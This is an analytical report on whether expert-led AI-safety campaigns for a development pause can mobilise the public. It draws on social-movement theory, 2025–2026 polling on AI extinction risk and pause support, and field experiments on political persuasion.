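# Whether expert-led advocacy can mobilise publics who do not share its aims

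## What it means for experts to mobilise a public

Expert-led advocacy is campaigning in which a small group with specialist knowledge sets the aims and arguments, then seeks support from people who did not help set them. Mobilisation means getting people to act for a cause, such as by signing a petition, voting, writing to a representative, giving money or marching. This is different from getting them to agree with the cause, and much of the research on social movements concerns the gap between agreement and action.

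The campaign over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a current example. Some researchers and policy specialists believe that AI carries an existential risk, meaning that it might kill all humans or permanently end human control of the future. Some of them want a pause, a halt to the development of more capable general AI systems, usually by international agreement. Specialists developed both the worry and the proposed remedy, and they now need, or think they need, the support of a public that began with different concerns. Sociologists and political scientists have studied this problem in other causes for decades.

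A campaign is expert-led if experts choose its aim, whether or not they are right. Residents who fight a waste incinerator may hire a toxicologist, but the campaign remains theirs because the toxicologist serves a demand they already had. In an expert-led campaign, the experts decide on the demand before they seek supporters, which leaves less room to compromise. The residents can accept a taller chimney if that would satisfy them, but experts who think only one measure would avert a danger cannot swap it for a more popular one without giving up the point of the campaign.

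### Four ways of not sharing an aim

Some people do not share a campaign's aims because they are indifferent to the issue. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) use the term "bystander public" for people who witness a movement but do not oppose it. Such people may well give a pollster an opinion, but the issue lacks salience for them, meaning that it matters less than other demands on their time. A campaign has to win their attention before it can persuade them, and this takes a lot of resources. McCarthy and Zald add that movement organisations are usually short of resources, and that converting bystanders may not bring in new ones.

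Opponents may already be paying attention and disagree with the campaign because, for example, they expect AI to cure diseases or earn their living from it. More publicity can backfire by also mobilising people who will work against the campaign. Converting opponents is the hardest job in advocacy, but it is often unnecessary, since a campaign can also win by outvoting them or by giving them no reason to organise.

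Other people already agree but do nothing, and more persuasion is wasted on them. Some AI campaigners think this is the public they mostly face. In Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Michael Trazzi, who had spent a week on hunger strike outside the London offices of the AI company Google DeepMind, says the task is less to convince people than to tell them that they have a voice. Felix De Simone, an organiser at the advocacy group PauseAI US, likewise calls a pause in AI development broadly popular and sees the group's job as turning that popularity into action. Whether the two campaigners are right depends on what people believe and how firmly they believe it.

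The last group wants the same measure for other reasons. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit AI-generated scripts, and some local communities protest against data centres. Either might back a restriction on AI development without considering existential risk. They don't need to be persuaded that restriction is good, but the experts must bargain with them over which restriction to seek, how long it should last, and who speaks for the coalition. Critics of a mass movement expect the experts to lose that bargain. Such partners fit McCarthy and Zald's theory, in which people who supply a movement with money, facilities and even labour may have no commitment to the values behind it.

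A campaign that mistakes one of these publics for another will waste money. For example, a frightening advertisement may get an indifferent viewer's attention, but it does little for someone who already agrees and has nobody to go to a demonstration with.

### From agreeing to turning up

In 1984 the Dutch social psychologist Bert Klandermans named the two tasks. Consensus mobilisation is convincing people to support a movement's ends and means, and action mobilisation is getting sympathisers to take part. Klandermans and Dirk Oegema later divided the path to participation into four steps. A person has to sympathise with the cause, receive an appeal to take part, want to join the particular action on offer, and face no obstacle on the day, such as illness or a shift at work.

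Consensus mobilisation covers the first step and action mobilisation the other three. Writing about the demonstrations of 15 February 2003 against war in Iraq, Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) describe the last three steps as tasks for an organiser: telling people what is happening, where and when; making sure that the pros of going outweigh the cons; and helping those who want to go overcome any obstacles.

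Klandermans and Oegema's own example, published in 1987, was a large demonstration against the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands. According to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals join movements, 74% of the people in their sample opposed the missiles and 4% took part in the demonstration. Those who went had contact with the peace movement, knew others who intended to go, and had no job or illness keeping them at home. They also believed that the demonstration would push the Dutch government to do something about the nuclear arms race, though they did not have to think it would stop the missiles.

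Because each step filters the people who got through the one before, turnout is a product of four proportions:

*turnout = share who sympathise × share of those whom the appeal reaches × share of those who want to go × share of those who get there*

In the Dutch case the first factor was 0.74, so the other three multiplied together came to about 0.054. If the peace movement had won over everyone who disagreed with it and the later steps had stayed the same, turnout would have risen from 4% to 5.4%. Even that estimate is generous, since late converts would probably have been less keen than the people who already agreed. Doubling the product of the other three factors would have raised turnout to 8%. By contrast, for a cause that starts with the sympathy of one person in ten, persuasion could raise turnout up to tenfold.

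The same chapter reports two related studies that show more closely where people drop out. Oegema and Klandermans (1994) followed a petition against the missiles. Of the people who at first meant to sign, 18.2% had changed their minds several months later. Of those who had not changed their minds, 14.8% still failed to sign. About seven in ten of the original group therefore stuck to their intention and signed, even though signing takes only a minute. Weak commitment contributed to both losses. People also changed their minds when those around them gave no support, and failed to sign when they had little contact with others who had signed.

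The other study comes from Pennsylvania, where an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 led to the temporary evacuation of more than 150,000 residents. Local people formed an organisation to keep the plant shut and to monitor the clean-up. Among residents who agreed with those goals, 13% took part in its activities. Walsh and Warland (1983) asked the rest why they had not, and the answers fit Klandermans's later steps fairly well:

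| Where people dropped out | Reasons they gave | Share of non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| The appeal did not reach them | Unaware of the organisation (26%); never invited to join (8%) | 34% |
| They did not want to take part | Opposed to joining any group (9%); disliked the tactics (6%); felt politically powerless (5%); thought others could do the job (5%); denied that the problem was serious (4%); found it too technical (2%) | 31% |
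| Something stood in the way | Family and personal preoccupations (18%); economic pressures (7%); social pressures (2%) | 27% |
| Other | | 8% |

Residents of a district that had just lived through a nuclear accident most often answered that they had never heard of the organisation. Theorists would have expected a different answer. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational people leave the work of a campaign to others, because they will enjoy its results either way. Only 5% of these residents gave that kind of reason, although people don't like to admit to it.

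Small turnouts are normal, and 4% of a population at one demonstration is high. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, notes that even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, 6 to 7% of people reported joining a lawful demonstration in the past year, and about a quarter had signed a petition. Low numbers do not show that a movement is weak. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2023), in *Dynamics of Demand*, argue that a viable movement needs a large pool of sympathisers from which to draw its few activists.

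Campaigners fill only part of that reservoir. *Dynamics of Mobilization* (2023), a chapter of the same book, distinguishes consensus mobilisation from consensus formation, which is the unplanned change in opinion as people talk, read and watch the news. An expert group controls its own message but has very little control over consensus formation.

Expert-led advocacy may also be at a disadvantage at the second step. In the Dutch study, friends, relatives and neighbours influenced who intended to go more than contact from a peace organisation did, and Klandermans observes that organisers tend to recruit first among the people they know. Experts mostly know other experts, so a group with no acquaintances in a town can persuade people there and still have nobody to pass on the invitation.

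### Grievances or resources

The four steps depend on somebody already organising. Until the 1970s, the leading American theories explained movements as the result of grievances. According to these theories, discontent grows in a population, people come to share a belief about its cause, and a movement follows. McCarthy and Zald doubted this sequence, partly because several studies had found little or no link between people's actual or felt deprivation and their willingness to act together.

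Their alternative, resource mobilisation theory, starts from the supply of money, labour, facilities and legitimacy, and from the organisations that gather and use them. They assume that any society has enough discontent to support a movement. For some purposes, McCarthy and Zald go further and suggest that grievances "may be defined, created, and manipulated by issue entrepreneurs and organizations". Their example is the campaign for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. A lobbying group created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised senior citizens to support Medicare only after the bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining about their care.

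Outsiders with resources can evidently organise people who had not organised themselves, but the example does not show that they can create a need. McCarthy and Zald concede that the elderly did lack money for medical care, so the union lobby was organising people around a need they already felt in their household budgets. Experts who warn of a future catastrophe have a harder job, because their public has not yet felt the harm.

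The theory also distinguishes a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals, from its constituents, who give it resources. A conscience constituent gives time or money without expecting to benefit personally if the cause wins, as northern white liberals did in the civil rights movement of the American South. If an existential risk is real, everyone alive stands to benefit from averting it, so the cause has, strictly speaking, hardly any conscience constituents. But McCarthy and Zald also distinguish potential beneficiaries from adherents, and mention women who opposed the women's movement but might still gain from the jobs it opened up. Many potential beneficiaries of AI safety do not see themselves as such, and a campaign cannot count on their self-interest until they do.

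The two theories predict different courses for a campaign begun by experts. If grievances drive movements, the campaign will stay small, whatever its budget, until people feel wronged themselves. Its turning points will be events like an accident or a wave of lay-offs, and it will recruit best where the harm is worst. If resources drive movements, the campaign can start as soon as somebody pays for it. It will grow as donations increase, and its early backers will be comfortable people who sympathise. It will probably become what McCarthy and Zald call a professional movement organisation, which appeals mainly to conscience adherents and asks few of its supporters to do any work.

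The resource prediction is the easier one to fulfil, but it could be fulfilled without mobilising any public. An office with forty paid staff, funding from three foundations and no members would support the theory. McCarthy and Zald also called their theory partial, and based it mostly on left-wing American organisations.

Later research has kept something from each side. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013), in *The social psychology of protest*, place grievances at the heart of every protest but accept the objection that grievances are far more common than protest. People also have to believe that acting together can change something, and it helps if they identify with the group that is acting. A meta-analysis they cite found that feeling indignant moves people to act more than merely judging that they are getting less than they should. An estimate of the probability of extinction is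 closer to a judgement than to a feeling. But it could still give rise to a grievance of the kind they trace to violated principles, if people came to think that companies were risking their lives without asking them.

### AI safety moves outside

AI safety began as an inside game, which seeks change through private access to decision-makers, rather than an outside game, which seeks it through public pressure on them. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes these early years, along with campaigns against autonomous weapons and protests by technology workers. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 led to a research agenda and an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. A second, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, led to a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. Others in the field advised governments.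 The letter and the principles were public, but their influence came from the standing of the people who signed them.

Belfield explains the successes of this period with the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want the same policy. Nuclear weapons scientists and strategists played this role in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Such communities do best when the issue is uncertain, prominent and technical, respected data exist, and policy is at an early stage. They also need access to decision-makers, credibility, and more unity than their rivals. Belfield judged these conditions broadly favourable in 2020, but warned that the terms of debate would become fixed, that the issue might become more political, and that the experts' opportunity for influence might shrink.

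Access continued to produce results for a few years. Transformer credits it with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, with the British AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading companies to test their models, and with testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to delay and weaken its act. In August 2025 a network of political funds backed by technology investors and executives launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

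These setbacks made the outside game more attractive, but some campaigners, including PauseAI, had already taken it up in 2023, when the inside game was close to its best results. The writer Erik Hoel argued that year that AI safety advocates should copy the climate movement, because in 1970 nobody had a foolproof plan to solve climate change and activism was still the right response. Distrust of the AI companies was another motive. De Simone, who came to AI from environmental policy, learned from climate campaigning that activists should not trust an industry or let it set the narrative, and objects to colleagues who sort AI companies into good and bad. Much of the inside game consisted of safety researchers taking jobs at those companies, and critics feared that their presence helped legitimise the race for more powerful models.

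The political scientist Thomas Rochon, as cited by Klandermans, distinguishes critical communities, which develop new ideas, from movements, which try to win social and political acceptance for them. Not every idea that flourishes in a critical community can move people to act in a movement. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written in 2025 from within Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, found no mass movement on AI. It lists five ingredients of a movement: grievances, resources, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, and political openings. It judged that grievances about AI were scattered and that the public was more infatuated with AI than afraid of it.

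A campaign can lobby lawmakers and build popular support at the same time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes encouragement from the British campaign against the slave trade, which did both. A small number of people started it, among them former slaves, lawyers, members of parliament and religious leaders. Parliament banned the trade twenty years after they founded their committee in 1787, and the full abolition of slavery took about three decades more. Campaigners who expect AI to match human abilities within a few years think they have less time.

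## What the public already thinks about AI risk

Whether De Simone is right that a pause is broadly popular depends on what pollsters ask. Polls on AI measure at least three things: whether people believe in the danger, whether they support a particular policy, and how much AI matters to them relative to other issues. In American polls from 2026, about six in ten respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, about half preferred a pause to continued development, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

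### Belief in the danger

The research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Respondents rated the risk that AI will destroy humanity on a scale from none to almost certain. Depending on the country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the results. Between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. On average, 12% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain.

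The timing of the interviews matters because AI risk was in the headlines. Five days before they began, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about superhuman AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called for slower development.

In the United States, belief differed little by party. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports Public First's American results by 2024 presidential vote. Among both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17% thought destruction was almost certain. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61% of Trump's voters and 72% of Harris's.

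A moderate risk is a fairly low threshold, and polls that use other thresholds get very different results. Concern is an even lower threshold, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. One person could consistently give all of these answers, since it is reasonable to worry about something that will probably not happen. An advocate can fairly say that most Americans think AI might destroy humanity, but not that most expect it to.

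The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take up AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. According to one forum post, Seismic found that concern about loss of control over AI had fallen from 67% to 36%. But Seismic's own researchers, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), say in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern has held steady at around 60% across various polls, and cite their survey and a 2023 British government survey as examples.

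This report uses the researchers' version because they did their fieldwork in a single month, so their survey could not by itself have recorded a fall. The forum post's two percentages may come from different questions, such as one about concern and one about likelihood, but this is a guess. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, which fits the low figure in The Argument's poll.

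### Support for a pause

Public First asked people in six countries whether AI is already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because more powerful AI will bring significant benefits. In every country, more people favoured a pause. The Romanian news outlet Digi24 reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, against 30% to 40% for continuing.

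A few days earlier the polling firm Data for Progress had found much higher support for a stricter proposal. Its question concerned a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and 68% of likely voters were in favour, Common Dreams reports. Side by side, the two American results look like this:

| | Public First for Politico | Data for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| What people had to decide | Pause, because AI is good enough now and a pause reduces risk, or continue, because more powerful AI brings significant benefits | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI development until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligent AI permanently |
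| Who answered | 2,064 adults | More than 1,300 likely voters |
| Date | Interviews 13–15 September 2026 | Published 9 September 2026 |
| For the restriction | 48% | 68% |
| Against | 31% | 25% |
| Undecided | 22% | 7% |
| On the right | 44% of Trump voters | 63% of Republicans |
| On the left | 58% of Harris voters | 72% of Democrats |

The September warnings cannot explain the gap, because the higher figure came first. Data for Progress published its poll the day after Coxon resigned.

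Undecided respondents account for part of the 20-point gap between support for the bill and support for the pause. Among people who took a side, 73% backed the bill and 61% backed the pause, a gap of 12 points. Public First interviewed adults in general, many of whom do not vote and may follow politics less closely. The undecided share was 22% overall but only 16% among Trump voters and 13% among Harris voters, so it must have been much higher among people who had voted for neither.

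The content of the questions probably explains most of the remaining difference. Public First named the alternative to a pause and mentioned a benefit of it. A support-or-oppose question leaves respondents to imagine what will happen if the bill fails, and many may picture AI companies doing as they like. People are also slightly inclined to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

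The bill also gives people more reasons to support it than Public First's pause did. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) proposes a pause that would last until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Someone can support that because they want a regulator, because superintelligence frightens them, or because a temporary halt sounds modest. Public First's pause had no stated end and came with the claim that AI is already good enough. A person who hopes AI will find a treatment for their illness may reject that claim and still want strict safety rules. A condition also seems to have helped in an earlier poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI. Just under two-thirds of American adults in that poll supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven".

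These comparisons are imperfect because each involves different people and different months. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, avoided this problem by putting several choices to the same 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. But when the only options were a temporary ban or no rules, 63% chose the ban and 17% no rules.

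Support for a ban therefore stood at 21% or 63% in the same sample, depending on the other options offered. The difference need not reflect confusion, since a voter who prefers standards to a ban and a ban to no rules would give both answers. For many Americans, a ban is a second choice that they will accept if the alternative is no rules.

A CBS News and YouGov poll conducted on 16 to 18 September found the same preference. Very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely when they could say "slow down" instead, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked only about pace, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans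 chose "too fast". De Simone can point to a majority for caution almost everywhere, but a pause loses its majority when voters can choose safety standards instead.

### Why answers shift with the question

Some of this movement comes from people who had no opinion until somebody asked for one. In a study published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati what they thought of the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. About a third gave a view. An interviewer had asked them a serious question, and they inferred what they could from the name.

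John Zaller, another political scientist, offered a general explanation in 1992. He argued that most people do not have a finished opinion on each issue. They have a loose collection of considerations, often conflicting, and they answer from whichever ones come to mind. The wording of a question and the questions before it affect which ones do. On a familiar subject such as abortion, a person's considerations usually favour one side, so wording makes little difference. On an unfamiliar subject, people have few considerations to draw on, and a single phrase can change their answer.

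Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, holds several views about AI at once. Theusch mainly worries about losing work to self-driving trucks, but the film *Terminator* also comes up. A question about employment would probably elicit the worry about trucks, and a question about human survival the worry about robots. Theusch also thinks one person can do nothing to control AI, which a question about support for a policy would not reveal.

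Many people also hold views on AI that are hard to reconcile. CBS News found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, yet also want it to slow down. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of earlier polling, likewise concludes that many people in the United States and Britain hold mixed or even inconsistent views. Nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters told Public First that the United States should not fall behind other countries on AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Opponents of a pause could probably win over some of the 44% of these voters who favour one by reminding them about China.

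However, people whose answers change with a question's wording may still hold firm opinions. Researchers surveyed 24,493 people in 11 countries in 2024 and 2025 about AI that replaces workers, and Social Europe (2026) reports that the scenario in the question mattered at least as much as the respondent's ideology. Support for strict regulation was highest when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside them. People can reasonably answer differently in these cases. To tell a considered answer from an improvised one, a pollster would have to interview the same people again, or give them the opposing arguments and see whose answers change.

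Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, thinks the public's fear of AI is shallow. In every country that Public First polled except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. Chilson calls the results a classic technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience with it, and he expects them to gain that experience. If he is right, advocates are relying on opinions that will fade as people find uses for AI.

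The evidence so far gives this prediction little support. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60, although younger people generally use AI more. CBS News found that more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, but they still tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Experience with AI can evidently make people like using it without reducing their fear of its effects.

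### How much the issue matters

Most voters who think extinction likely do not rank AI as an important issue. In The Argument's poll from early summer, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain adds that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue, which leaves roughly 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI as important.

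If belief in extinction had no connection with making AI a priority, about 1.6% of voters (27% of 6%) would still do both by chance. The actual figure, 2%, is hardly different after allowing for rounding. People who think AI will probably end humanity were therefore only slightly more likely than everyone else, if at all, to call it a top issue. About two-thirds of those who put AI near the top did not think extinction likely, so they were presumably concerned about jobs, children or electricity bills. Still, 2% of American registered voters is more than three million people, far more than any AI safety group has organised.

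The September warnings did not, at first, move AI from last place among voters' concerns. That month, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had run for Congress on AI regulation and lost, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last among the 13 issues they said they cared about. Bores's group had good reason to hope for AI to rank higher, which makes the result easier to trust.

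Seismic's survey had found much the same in Europe and the United States a year earlier. Respondents ranked the use of AI below problems including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues add evidence from online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. Yet Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) announced the survey under the headline that the public was ready to mobilise. It based this claim on five groups it judged closest to taking civic action. A population that gives AI low priority can still contain a few receptive groups, but they do not represent the public as a whole.

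A Public First survey found otherwise. It asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about the next five years, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The time frame probably explains much of the difference. Many people who expect AI to become a serious problem do not yet treat it as one when they decide how to vote.

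Politico's question about the destruction of humanity gave no timeframe. A respondent could say that AI might destroy humanity one day, assume that the day is far off, and vote on the price of food. Such a person already accepts that the danger exists, so advocates have to argue that it is close. Advocates and the public may also have very different expectations of where AI is heading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, finds wide gaps between experts and the public over AI's effects on employment, the economy and healthcare.

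Two-thirds of voters in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the CBS exit poll, but not the most crucial issue.

The NBC figure measures what voters think of AI, not how much the issue matters to them. The CBS figure doesn't show how AI ranks against other issues, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor. NBC did ask for the single most important issue facing the country, and 39% chose the economy and 33% the state of democracy, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a Romanian report on the results. But AI was not among the six options, so the result doesn't show how many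 voters would have chosen it.

CBS also asked about data centres, which people mostly oppose for reasons other than existential risk. Quinnipiac's September poll found that nearly three-quarters of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community, including 55% of Republicans, 76% of independents and 85% of Democrats. According to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), the pollster Tim Malloy attributed the opposition to worries about the environment, noise and energy use. Nearly three-quarters also said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI. These answers show which side voters favour, but they may still choose a candidate for entirely different reasons.

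Jain expects the salience of AI to change suddenly, if it changes at all. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, showed that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI similarly salient.

### Which public advocates face

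Few Americans are committed opponents of restraints on AI. About three in ten would rather continue development than pause it, but only 8% think AI is moving too slowly, and only 8% of likely voters prefer no regulation to safety standards. Most people who reject a pause are open to some restraint, and a campaign that treated them as enemies would give up possible support for weaker measures.

The number of people who already agree is harder to estimate, and a campaign needs it to decide how to spend its money. For a group that wants a halt, the share of sympathisers in the turnout formula could be 68%, based on support for the Sanders and Casar bill, or 21%, based on support for a ban when standards are also an option. If it is 68%, winning over everyone else could raise turnout by less than half, so organisers should concentrate on finding and inviting sympathisers. If it is 21%, persuasion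 could raise turnout almost fivefold. Trazzi and De Simone in effect assume the higher number. The lower one is the safer guide once a legislature is considering several proposals, because opponents of a pause can then offer standards, which voters prefer.

The public leans towards the advocates' views on AI risk when asked, but most people still give the issue little priority. The easiest people to reach are those who already act on AI for their own reasons, such as residents fighting a data centre. They are organised and angry, but stopping the data centre in their town might satisfy them completely.

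## How far campaigns change people's minds

If only about a fifth of American voters prefer a ban on more powerful AI when safety standards are also on offer, a campaign for a halt has to change minds as well as organise people who already agree. Political scientists have measured how often campaigns change minds, mostly by sending a message to randomly chosen people and comparing their views with everyone else's. A single message usually has a small effect or none, and small effects tend to fade. But most of this research is about contests between parties, and AI risk is not yet a partisan issue.

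### Hearing a message and accepting it

John Zaller's idea that people answer pollsters from a loose collection of considerations is one part of a larger model. The rest of it explains how new considerations get into the collection. A person has to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then has to accept it:

*P(change) = P(reception) × P(acceptance given reception)*

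People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at rejecting messages that clash with their values. The course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains that people resist an argument only if they know enough to see how it relates to their existing leanings.

Suppose that a message runs against the values of everyone who might hear it. With invented but plausible numbers, the model gives this result:

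| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it if they receive it | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

People who pay little attention to politics would be easy to persuade, but they seldom hear the message. The most attentive people hear it and reject it. People in the middle change their minds most because they hear a good deal of political news but don't know enough to resist the message.

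If a louder campaign raised the shares of people who received its message to 60%, 80% and 95%, the shares who changed their minds would be 30%, 32% and 9.5% respectively. Almost all the gain would come from people who had not been listening before.

The pattern also changes when nobody knows which side their values favour. People learn this largely from elite cues, which are signals of where politicians, experts and other prominent figures stand. Without these cues, attentive people have little basis for resisting a message. If half of those who received the message accepted it at every level of attention, the share changing their minds would rise with attention, from 10% to 30% to 45%. AI risk is still fairly close to this situation, since Trump and Harris voters differ only modestly over it. Under the model, if one party adopted a pause and the other attacked it, attentive supporters of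 the second party would be the first to turn against the pause.

Zaller (1991) extended the model to two opposing messages in *Information, Values, and Opinion*. The extended model predicts that when both sides campaign hard, opinion will divide along existing loyalties, most sharply among attentive people. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested this in *The RAS Model*, using interviews with 3,609 voters over the 47 days of the 1988 Canadian election campaign. The main issue in that election was a free trade agreement with the United States.

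The results supported the reception half of the model, as 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. The acceptance half failed because, among voters who leaned against the agreement, the least aware turned away from it during the campaign at least as far as the most aware. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when an issue dominates an election, everybody who hears the arguments can connect them to their values. They also complain that the theory is hard to refute, because its predictions depend on how intense and familiar a message is, and nobody has defined either term precisely.

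Zaller still considers the core of the model sound, but concedes in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the book that presented it gave too much weight to opinions that elites can induce in surveys and too little to opinions that they cannot easily shape. For advocates, the reception step is the safer guide, because even a good argument cannot persuade people who never encounter it.

### What election campaigns achieve

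Doorstep visits, phone calls and leaflets hardly change how Americans vote in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine studies of their own. Their best guess is that a contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and they think the earlier research could support a figure of one in 175 at most. Including their own studies, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 percentage points, with a margin of error that comfortably included zero.

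Poor canvassing does not explain why Working America, the organisation that ran the new studies, failed to persuade voters in the 2016 general election. It had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, and it raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in the same general election. Voters were not tired of canvassers either, since the vast majority had received no other persuasive visit. Kalla and Broockman think that by the autumn people have already learned what they want to know about the candidates, and that most of them decide by party.

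Campaigns do better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't go by party label. Of the exceptions, this one most resembles AI risk. A state ballot measure on AI would fit it closely if the parties stayed out, but a general election candidate who supports a pause would not, because voters would still see a Democrat or a Republican. By the same finding, advertisements from the industry's political funds should change few votes in a general election. They may matter more in primaries, where Kalla and Broockman note that interest groups may find it easier to threaten officeholders.

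Early contact can also work, but the effect does not last. In late August 2016, canvassing by Working America raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about six points. The gain had disappeared by election day, and the same canvassing had no effect when the group repeated it in the final weeks. The effect of television advertising for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas wore off within a week. AI safety advocates are arguably in this early period now, when many people have heard little from the other side. A survey taken just after an advertisement might show a large gain that would disappear once the industry replied.

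Campaigns occasionally succeed late in a general election by finding unusually persuadable voters. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it. It then wrote to them to correct the mistaken belief that the Republican senator consistently supported abortion rights. This changed the vote by about four points. Working America also used early experiments to decide whose doors to knock on. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in a summary that the better targeting gained it an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state. They warn elsewhere that such late successes could be flukes.

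An AI group could copy the Oregon method by finding voters who want strict rules on AI and sending them a letter saying that their senator opposes any rules. The letter would probably change fewer votes than the one in Oregon, because many people would abandon a candidate over abortion, but few would yet do so over AI.

These experiments mostly measured the effect of one contact at a time, and they measured support for candidates rather than opinions about policy. They leave out the effects of news coverage, changes in a candidate's own position, and advocacy over many years. Americans' acceptance of gay rights shows that opinion can change a great deal when all three continue for decades, but many AI campaigners think they have less time than that.

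### Longer conversations

In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green in which a short doorstep conversation seemed to have a lasting effect on people's views of same-sex marriage. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found problems with the study when they tried to repeat it, and *Science* retracted it on 28 May 2015. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) reports that LaCour had admitted to falsifying some details of the study, including some about the data collection. According to PBS, LaCour denied the claims against the study but said the original data no longer existed.

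Deep canvassing turned out to work. In this method, a canvasser talks with a voter for about ten minutes, asks for the voter's views, listens without judging, and exchanges stories about personal experience. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami, where campaigners feared a backlash against a new law that protected transgender people from discrimination. The researchers first recruited 1,825 voters to what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, then randomly assigned them to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Canvassers reached 501 of the voters.

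Voters in the first group felt about ten points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100. Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians improved by less than that, on average, between 1998 and 2012. The difference was still there three months later. It appeared among Republicans as well as Democrats, and among people who had begun less sympathetic than average. The conversations also raised support for the law, but only once the survey included a definition of "transgender". An advertisement attacking such laws lowered support in both groups, but the gap between them remained.

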